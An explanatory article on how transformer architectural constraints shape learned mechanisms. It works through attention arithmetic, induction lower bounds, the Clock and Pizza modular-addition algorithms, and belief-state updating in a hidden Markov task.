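# How architectural constraints shape the mechanisms transformers learn

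## The parts of a transformer and the limits built into them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by moving information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, until those probabilities fit a large body of text.

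Engineers choose a network's architecture before training sets its weights. An architectural constraint is a limit on what a component can compute, whatever its weights are. A mechanism is the series of internal steps a trained network uses to compute its output. Two networks can compute the same input-output function by different mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that reverse-engineers trained networks to identify their mechanisms and describe them as steps a person can follow.

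### One token through one layer

When a transformer processes the text "The cat sat", with each word treated as one token, it first looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "sat" starts the residual stream at that position, a running vector that later layers read from and every layer adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes the negative.

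A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). In most current designs each block reads a normalised copy of the residual vector $x$ and adds its result to the original:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Block}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the version now most common, RMSNorm, as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector of $n$ entries by their root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

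$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

With the gain set to one, RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (30, 40) to (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by the gain, and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains. Before the gain is applied, both operations produce a vector of length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, so the vector lies on a sphere. The gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output can never leave it.

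Where the normalisation sits also matters. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after each addition. The arrangement above, called pre-norm, normalises only the copy that a block reads and leaves the stream at whatever size the additions have given it. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes some exceptions. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, and Google's Gemma 3 normalises both the input and the output of the attention block.

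The attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. Call the position that receives information the destination, $d$, and a position that supplies it a source, $s$. From here on $x$ stands for the normalised copy. A head multiplies $x_d$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_d$, and multiplies $x_s$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector $k_s$. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_{\text{head}}$, is the attention score. (Without the division, scores tend to grow with the length of the vectors.) The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

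$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_d\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}{\sum_{s'\le d} e^{\,q_d\cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs only over the destination and the positions before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, stops a model that predicts the next token from seeing that token. Dot products by themselves carry no information about word order, so designers supply it separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings, while Meta's Llama models rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

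What the head moves is a third vector, the value. Two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, produce it from the source: $v_s = W_O W_V x_s$. The head's update to the residual stream at the destination is the weighted sum

$$c_d = \sum_{s\le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s$$

This notation comes from *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025). Vaswani and colleagues used "value" only for $W_V x_s$, concatenated the outputs of all heads, and multiplied the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the output matrix and adding up the heads' updates.

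Once the heads have added their updates, the MLP reads only the normalised vector at "sat", so only the attention heads move information between positions. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each, and uses a second matrix to return the list to the width of the stream. In the original transformer, the widths were 512, 2,048 and 512 again, and the non-linear function replaced negative numbers with zero. Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which the MLP computes two of these longer lists, applies a smooth non-linear function to one, and multiplies the two entry by entry (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*).

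After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "sat" into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the final normalisation, every step from the residual stream to the logits is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this linearity to write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. An analyst can therefore ask how much a single head raised or lowered the logit of a single token.

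### A head with numbers in it

Suppose a head has $d_{\text{head}} = 4$, so the scores are the dot products divided by 2. The query at "sat" has dot products of −2, 0 and 2 with the keys at "The", "cat" and "sat", which gives scores of −1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 0.368, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 4.086. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

At "cat", only two sources are available. If their dot products are −6 and −4, their scores are −3 and −2. The exponentials are 0.050 and 0.135, so the weights are 0.269 and 0.731. "The" has nothing before it, so its weight on itself is 1, whatever its score.

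| Destination | Weight on "The" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| "cat" | 0.269 | 0.731 | – | 1 |
| "sat" | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1 |

Every weight is positive because the exponential of any number is positive, though a very low score gives a weight close to zero. Both scores at "cat" are lower than any score at "sat", but the weights in the "cat" row still sum to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row, so adding 10 to every score in the row would leave the weights unchanged.

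Now give the three sources two-dimensional values: (2, 0) for "The", (−1, 1) for "cat" and (0, −2) for "sat". The update at "sat" is

$$c_{\text{sat}} = 0.090\,(2,0) + 0.245\,(-1,1) + 0.665\,(0,-2) \approx (-0.06,\,-1.09)$$

Both entries are negative although no attention weight is. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can hold numbers of either sign, so a value may point in any direction, including one that lowers the logit of a particular word. The attention weights only average the three values, so the update at "sat" has to fall inside the triangle with those values as its corners, wherever training puts them. Training also cannot make "The" push one way at "cat" and the opposite way at "sat", because the value of "The" is (2, 0) for both, and they differ only in how much of it they receive.

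### Where a head looks and what it copies

The scores and the values in the example were unrelated, and Elhage and colleagues built their account of attention on this separation. The queries and keys affect the computation only through the product $W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$, called the QK circuit, which determines how much each position attends to each other position. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what vector the head copies from a position once it attends there. For example, a previous-token head, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), has a QK circuit that gives a high score to the position just before the destination and an OV circuit that writes a vector that in effect records which token was there.

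To show that the division is real, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only non-linearity was in computing the attention weights.

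The separation limits what a single head can do, which they illustrate with two English phrases. In a one-layer model, one head might help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and the value it copies from "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". It therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". No setting of that head's weights avoids this, because the value depends only on the source token.

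The size of a head also limits both circuits. The OV circuit is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream, but every vector that passes through it is compressed to $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama-3.1 8B as having a residual stream 4,096 wide and 32 heads per layer, which makes 128 dimensions per head. So one head can read 128 of the 4,096 directions at a source and write into 128 directions at the destination. The model's heads are also not fully separate, since groups of four share the same keys and values.

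### What training cannot change

Put generally, the standard design contains these limits:

- An attention weight is never negative, so a head cannot add a source's value at one destination and subtract it at another.
- The weights at each destination sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing, a fact that many researchers connect with attention sinks (tokens, usually the first, that receive most of a head's attention whatever the content).
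- Each block reads a normalised vector, so it receives the direction of the residual vector but not its overall size.
- A layer has a fixed number of heads, and each of them computes one set of weights per destination and carries at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions of information.
- All layers communicate through one residual stream of fixed width, and a network that stores more features than the stream has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

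Training sets everything the architecture does not fix, including the embeddings, the four matrices of every head, the MLP matrices, the gains and the unembedding. In Llama-3.1 8B, these contain about eight billion numbers. The architecture does not determine which head should attend to the previous token, or whether any head should.

Engineers can change the architecture, and many now do. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes open-weight models from autumn 2026 with several different designs. One 33-billion-parameter coding model still has a plain Llama-style stack of 52 layers. Tencent's Hy4 adds a gate to its attention and runs four residual streams in parallel. In Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 69 of the 93 attention layers use a different operation, Kimi Delta Attention. A constraint therefore applies to a particular design, and "for every setting of the weights" means every setting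 of that design's weights.

### How researchers establish a mechanism

Researchers cannot infer what a given network does from these limits alone. They have three main ways to find out, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the output changes. To ablate a head, a researcher runs the network, replaces the head's update $c_d$ with something uninformative, and lets the later layers run on the result. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the head's average update over many inputs, or its update on some other input (a resample ablation). Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that the damage reflects the unusual input to later layers as much as the loss of the head. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing head, which makes an important head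 look dispensable. A well-designed ablation is causal evidence that the network uses a component, but much weaker evidence of what the component computes.

Linear probing tests whether a chosen property of the input can be read from the residual stream. A researcher collects residual vectors from many inputs, labels each with the property (say, whether the sentence is positive or negative) and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on new inputs means that the property can be read off along some direction. The classifier may, however, have learned the task by itself, so a common check is to retrain it on randomised labels and see how well it does. Even a probe that passes this check gives only a correlation, because the information may be present in the stream without any later layer using it.

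The most demanding method is to predict the weights or activations first, then compare them with the trained ones. Piotrowski and colleagues do this for small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random source that moves between states an observer cannot see. From the source's transition probabilities, they calculate what a head's attention weights and values should be if the head tracks the belief state (the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far) as well as the form of attention permits.

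Such a comparison needs some care because many settings of the weights produce the same computation. Ignoring normalisation, one can rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing any output, so an individual entry of $W_V$ means little. Attention weights do not depend on the rotation, so a researcher can compare them with a prediction directly. For vectors in the stream, a researcher should compare their arrangement relative to one another, and Piotrowski and colleagues sometimes rotate their axes slightly to line up the predicted and learned arrangements. Each such adjustment makes it a little easier for the prediction to fit, so a match is most convincing when the theory has few free parameters.

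## What it means for an architecture to dictate a mechanism

When a trained network matches a prediction, we learn what it computes, but not whether the architecture allows other mechanisms. Researchers who write that an architecture "forces" or "dictates" a mechanism may mean that alternatives are impossible, that they are inefficient, or only that training tends not to produce them. These claims require different kinds of evidence.

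Every alternative mechanism is impossible if no setting of the weights produces the behaviour in another way. Only a proof can establish this, because training can fail to find weights that work even when they exist. The single head that cannot separate "keep … in mind" from "keep … at bay" is a simple case. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives such a proof for attention sinks on one synthetic task.

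An architecture may allow alternative mechanisms but require more heads, width or depth for them. Showing this takes both a lower bound (a proof that any network using an alternative must have at least a certain size) and a matching construction (explicit weights that carry out the preferred mechanism at a smaller size). The lower bound rules out small alternatives that nobody has thought of, and the construction rules out the possibility that every mechanism for the task needs a network that large.

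If training favours one mechanism but the network could also implement others, proofs about what the weights can represent do not show which mechanism it will learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that networks can represent addition using sine and cosine waves, but this does not mean training must find that solution. Researchers usually test a component's influence by changing it, keeping the data and everything else the same, and training both versions many times, because two single runs may differ only through their random starting weights.

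### The cost of induction in a single layer

Induction means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the string *baebcabebdea* as an example. The final token is *a*, and the previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the answer is *b*.

A two-layer transformer can do this with one head per layer. A previous-token head in layer one writes a record of the preceding token into each position. An induction head in layer two, at the final *a*, attends to a position whose record is *a* and copies the *b* there. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that this works without any MLP. A single layer has no such record to read, so the key at that *b* depends only on the token *b* and its position. The final *a* therefore gives that *b* the same attention score whichever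 letter came before it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large a single layer must be to get around this. Suppose the layer has $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves induction for sequences of length $n$ over just three symbols, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product of the three must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, plus precision that grows as $\log n$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. The gap in size is therefore exponential.

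The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has $k$ bits and Bob has an index $i$. Alice, who does not know $i$, sends Bob one message, from which Bob must work out bit number $i$. Alice has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would share a message and Bob would sometimes be wrong. Now let Alice and Bob build a sequence together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a "?" just before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and both know that a final "?" comes at the end. With bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and $i=2$, the sequence is

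$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

Induction at the final "?" finds the earlier "?" and returns the 0 after it, which is Alice's second bit.

In a single layer, each source's contribution to the final position depends only on its token, its position and a query that Alice and Bob both know. So for each head, Alice can add up the contributions from her positions and send Bob one averaged value vector and one total. Bob adds his part and finishes the computation. Alice sends at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, so $C\,hmp \ge k = (n-1)/2$. With two layers the argument fails, because Alice's positions can read Bob's symbols in layer one. The theorem allows any computation after the attention step, so a bigger MLP would not help a single layer.

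This result is mainly about how large a single layer must be to perform induction, and a large model's layer could be large enough. For one layer of Llama-3.1 8B with 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 2.1 million, so the bound by itself excludes single-layer induction only for inputs of millions of tokens. But if the layer's size stays fixed while inputs grow without limit, the same theorem makes single-layer induction impossible, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) presents the result this way. For two layers, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the construction to induction that matches the last several tokens instead of one.

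Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, trained Llama-style models of about 20 million parameters on random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model struggled, while a two-layer model learned the task perfectly. They then let each head in a one-layer model mix a position's key with the key just before it, and do the same with values. This added only four learned numbers per head, yet the modified model also learned the task perfectly, and faster than the two-layer one. So the standard layer probably failed because it lacked access to the preceding token, as in the proof, and not because it had too few parameters. Maitra (2026) reports in *Momentum Attention* that a different change to the queries and keys let one layer reach 83.4% on a related lookup task, compared with 1.2% for standard attention.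 The claim that induction needs two layers therefore applies only to standard attention at modest size.

### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case of training favouring one mechanism over another. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$, as when 10 o'clock plus three hours gives 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with $p=59$. In many of these networks, the number embeddings lay around a circle, and the networks seemed to use one of two algorithms to compute the sum from them.

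Both are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where the number $a$ sits at an angle of $30a$ degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. In coordinates, this requires multiplication, since $\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. Here are three pairs whose sum is 4:

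| Pair | Clock: sum of angles | Pizza: average of the two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 30° + 90° = 120° | (0.43, 0.75) |
| 7 and 9 | 210° + 270° = 480°, the same as 120° | (−0.43, −0.75) |
| 5 and 11 | 150° + 330° = 480°, the same as 120° | (0, 0) |

The MLP can compute the answer from an average $(x,y)$ using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). In one version from Zhong and colleagues, it computes $|x|-|y|$ and $(|x+y|-|x-y|)/\sqrt2$. For 1 and 3, these are −0.32 and 0.61, the coordinates of a point at 117°, close to 4's position at 120°. The logit of each candidate answer is the dot product of this point with the candidate's point on the circle. Here 4 has the highest logit, at 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 5. For 7 and 9, both coordinates of the average change sign, but the absolute values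 remove the change, so the logits are the same. But 5 and 11 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre and every logit is zero.

In general, with $w=2\pi k/p$ for a whole number $k$, the logits for a candidate $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}\approx\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks reduce the resulting errors by using several circles with different values of $k$, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

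Zhong and colleagues tested what selects the algorithm by blending each head's attention matrix with a constant one, from fully constant to fully ordinary. They classified the trained networks by whether the logits responded alike to changes in the two inputs and whether the correct logit depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$. At width 128, the learned algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn Clock. They suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number.

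An ordinary head can always attend equally to both numbers by setting its queries to zero, so Pizza is available even with full attention. If training still arrives at Clock, the architecture has made Clock more likely without ruling out Pizza. With constant attention, the head cannot multiply its inputs, so Clock would have to do its multiplication elsewhere in the network, and that added difficulty may explain why training arrives at Pizza instead. The result is also less general than the two names suggest, because the comparison covers only the 34% of one-layer networks that had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

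### Are they two algorithms?

Two later papers by an overlapping group argue that Clock and Pizza are more similar than they first appeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the ordinary theorem, for example, a whole number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, neurons of each frequency (each value of $k$) pick out a set of candidate answers, and the network combines these sets until one answer stands out. This description is deliberately abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures, and they accept that the low-level circuits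 may be very different.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as originally described, does not occur naturally. They trained hundreds of networks and examined all the first-layer MLP neurons of a given frequency together, before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs should form a circle there. With both constant and ordinary attention, they formed a filled disc, as expected from averaging, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. The Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published showed the same disc.

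The other two designs had no attention. The first added the two embeddings before the MLP, so each neuron applied the same weights to both, and the result had to be a disc again. The second placed the embeddings side by side, so each neuron had separate weights for the two numbers. Training then produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut), on which the two angles stay separate. Equal weights for the two halves would have produced a disc, so this design seems to have favoured the torus without dictating it. It looks like a clearer example of favouring than the difference between the two kinds of attention.

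Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues retested the two measures from 2023 and found that neither always separates constant from ordinary attention, although the distributions still differ, especially on the measure of how similarly the logits respond to the two inputs. The team also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to $a+b$ directly, and concluded that attention acts there as a weak non-linearity. The evidence therefore supports a difference of degree, with ordinary attention adding a little multiplication to a computation that mostly resembles Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites Clock and Pizza as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions, alongside the unifying account. How strongly an architecture seems to favour a mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms, so researchers should choose that level of detail before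 they compare the trained networks.

### Presence and need

A component's presence in a trained model doesn't prove that the model needed it. Induction heads are a good test case because they appear abruptly early in the training of language models, just as the models get much better at using earlier text. Many researchers took this timing as a sign that the heads are the general mechanism behind in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

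To test the idea, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained one one-billion-parameter model normally and another with the tokens that induction could predict, 31.7% of the total, left out of the loss. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads at some point gave over 80% of their attention to the token that induction would copy. In the altered model only one did, and accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on repetition over the first 5,000 training steps, so the effect depended on which tokens were left out.

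The altered model still learned tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Over 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. The main comparison used one random seed per condition, though two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter run showed similar trends. Some induction-like attention also survived, so the experiment shows that these abilities can develop with far fewer and weaker induction heads, but not that they can develop without any.

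Ablating the heads in the normal model could not have shown this, because only retraining tests whether a model could have learned to do without them. Even in a trained model, the component a researcher finds may be one of several that could do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five language models copying repeated sequences. A circuit here is a set of components and connections sufficient for a behaviour. The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. Yet connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A connection's presence in one of these circuits may reflect where the search happened to stop.

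## Non-negative attention weights and the two-head solution in a hidden Markov task

Whether the lack of negative attention weights limits a head depends on the data. A head does not need negative weights when a token's influence on later predictions only fades, but a single head cannot track an influence that changes sign from one step to the next. Piotrowski and colleagues trained small transformers on a hidden Markov model in which one adjustable parameter determines which case applies.

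### A source with three hidden states

The model, called the Mess3 process, has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and emits three tokens (0, 1 and 2), one per step. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, which can be at most ½, and otherwise stays where it is. The transition matrix, with a row for the old state and a column for the new one, is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-2x & x & x\\ x & 1-2x & x\\ x & x & 1-2x\end{pmatrix}$$

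The token depends on the new state. State 1 emits a 0 with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. State 2 emits a 1 with probability $\alpha$, and state 3 emits a 2 with probability $\alpha$, with the remaining probability again split equally between the other two tokens. So $x$ determines how often the state changes, and $\alpha$ determines how much a token reveals about the state.

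In one of the settings on which Piotrowski and colleagues trained, $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$. Before any token arrives, the belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This is the stationary distribution $\pi$, which stays the same when the source moves. If the first token is 0, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because state 1 is three times as likely as either of the others to emit a 0.

The next token is 1. The observer first allows for the move. The source may have stayed in state 1 or come from elsewhere, so the probability of state 1 is now 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and the other two have 0.26 each. The observer then multiplies these by the three states' probabilities of emitting a 1, which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The products are 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, and dividing by their total gives a new belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). In symbols, a belief $\eta$ followed by a token $z$ becomes

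$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $z$. The column of ones, $\mathbf 1$, adds up the entries of the numerator, so the new probabilities sum to one.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle called the probability simplex. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the centre is $\pi$. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself nearer one corner. The next token does the same to those copies, and so on, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Their arrangement is the belief geometry of the source.

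### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained on such a source would contain this geometry. They reasoned that to predict well at every later position, a network must distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures, even if both give the same probabilities for the next token.

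They trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64-entry residual vectors after the last layer. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of these vectors that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the projected points formed the fractal. A regression with 64 inputs might produce a target shape from almost anything, so they repeated it after shuffling the beliefs among the input sequences. The target was still a fractal, but the regression now mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the remaining 80%, and the fractal became gradually sharper during training.

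Shai and colleagues' second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, several of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal vectors closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). For this source, the belief-state geometry appeared only when they concatenated the residual vectors from all layers.

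The belief geometry depends little on the transformer's design. Shai and colleagues point to later work that found it in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR without representing the beliefs linearly. So the task does not require a linear representation, although training produced one. How a transformer computes beliefs from tokens is a separate question, and Shai and colleagues had not tested whether their networks contained a circuit for updating them.

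### From a chain of updates to a sum

Bayesian updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the one before it. A recurrent network could store the belief and update it at every token. In a one-layer transformer, the head processes all positions at once and takes only the embeddings as input, which contain no information about earlier tokens.

A token's effect on the exact belief depends on the tokens before it. With the numbers above, a first 0 raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a gain of 0.267. A second 0 raises it from 0.48 to 0.735, a gain of 0.255. After a long run of zeros, each new one raises it from 0.6 to 0.818, a gain of 0.218, and the source's next move returns it to 0.6. A head's value vector cannot reflect these differences because it depends only on the token and its position.

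Simplex (2025), the research group to which several of the team belong, explains the resulting problem in a progress report. The network has to estimate the hidden state by adding up contributions, each of which depends on one earlier position and not on the sequence as a whole. Piotrowski and colleagues propose what they call the constrained belief update. It starts from the stationary distribution. For each token so far, it asks how the belief about the present state would differ from $\pi$ if that token were the only one observed, and it adds all these differences:

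$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s\le d}\Big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\Big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$.

For Mess3 the terms are simple. A lone 0 at the present position gives the belief $(\alpha,\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2},\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2})$, so at $\alpha=0.6$ its correction is

$$u_0=(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)-\pi=(0.267,\,-0.133,\,-0.133).$$

The corrections for the other tokens, $u_1$ and $u_2$, have the same numbers in a different order. If the 0 came $n$ steps ago, the source has moved $n$ times since then, and each move multiplies the correction by $T$. To see what that does, write the matrix as

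$$T=(1-3x)\,I+x\,J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and every entry of $J$ is 1. The entries of a correction sum to zero, so multiplying it by $J$ gives zero. All that remains is the factor $1-3x$. After $n$ moves, the correction still points in the same direction and $(1-3x)^n$ multiplies its length, so the constrained update becomes

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s\le d}(1-3x)^{d-s}\,u_{z_s}.$$

The number $1-3x$ is an eigenvalue of $T$, meaning that $T$ scales certain vectors by this factor without turning them. Every transition matrix also has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the stationary distribution. In Mess3, $1-3x$ is the only other eigenvalue, and it applies in both directions of the triangle. For a source with several others, Piotrowski and colleagues split each correction into one part per eigenvalue $\lambda$, provided the matrix allows such a split, and each part changes by its own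 factor $\lambda^n$. The distance between two tokens affects the sum only through these powers. They say that attention implements a spectral algorithm, because mathematicians call this kind of decomposition spectral.

The sum is an approximation. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, it gives these probabilities for state 1:

| Tokens so far | Exact belief in state 1 | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
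| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of zeros | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots on repeated tokens because it counts every 0 as if it were the first.

### One head for a fading influence

At $x=0.15$ the factor is 0.55. A token's influence is 0.55 of its original strength one step later, 0.30 after two steps and 0.17 after three. All of these are positive, so one head can produce them, with the correction in the value vector and the decay in the attention weight. Piotrowski and colleagues assume that some linear map takes the residual stream to the plane of the triangle. If $v_s$ stands for a value vector after that map, the head has to satisfy

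$$A_{d,s}\,v_s=(1-3x)^{d-s}\,u_{z_s}\qquad\text{for } s<d.$$

The attention that a source receives must therefore fall by a factor of 0.55 with each further step. A token's value vectors must be parallel across all positions. A source that receives more attention than others at the same distance must have a shorter value vector, since only the product of attention and value vector matters.

The rule that weights sum to one might seem to rule this out. The influences add up to 1 at the first position, 1.55 at the second and 1.85 at the third, while the weights must add up to 1 at each. But the equation covers only earlier positions, and does not fix how much weight a position gives to itself. One pattern that satisfies everything exactly is:

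| Destination | Weight on 1st token | Weight on 2nd | Weight on 3rd | Weight on 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2nd | 0.550 | 0.450 | – | – |
| 3rd | 0.303 | 0.248 | 0.450 | – |
| 4th | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 0.450 |

The weights in each column shrink by a factor of 0.55 per row, and every row sums to one, apart from rounding. The lengths of the value vectors restore the right scale. The first token's value is $u$, and every later token's value is $u/0.45$, or about $2.22u$. After the tokens 0 and 1, the head's update at the second position is $0.55\,u_0+0.45\times2.22\,u_1$, which equals the required sum, $0.55\,u_0+u_1$.

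Other patterns work too, because the token's own embedding is already in the residual stream at its position. The embedding and the self-attended value only have to add up to the right correction:

$$\text{embedding}_d+A_{d,d}\,v_d=u_{z_d}.$$

If a head makes a position attend to itself more than the table specifies, the embedding can cancel the excess by including a small amount of the opposite vector. If the position attends to itself less than the table specifies, the embedding can add what is missing. A position's attention to itself can therefore take up whatever weight the earlier tokens leave over. The training sequences had no special start token, where a head might otherwise have put the spare weight.

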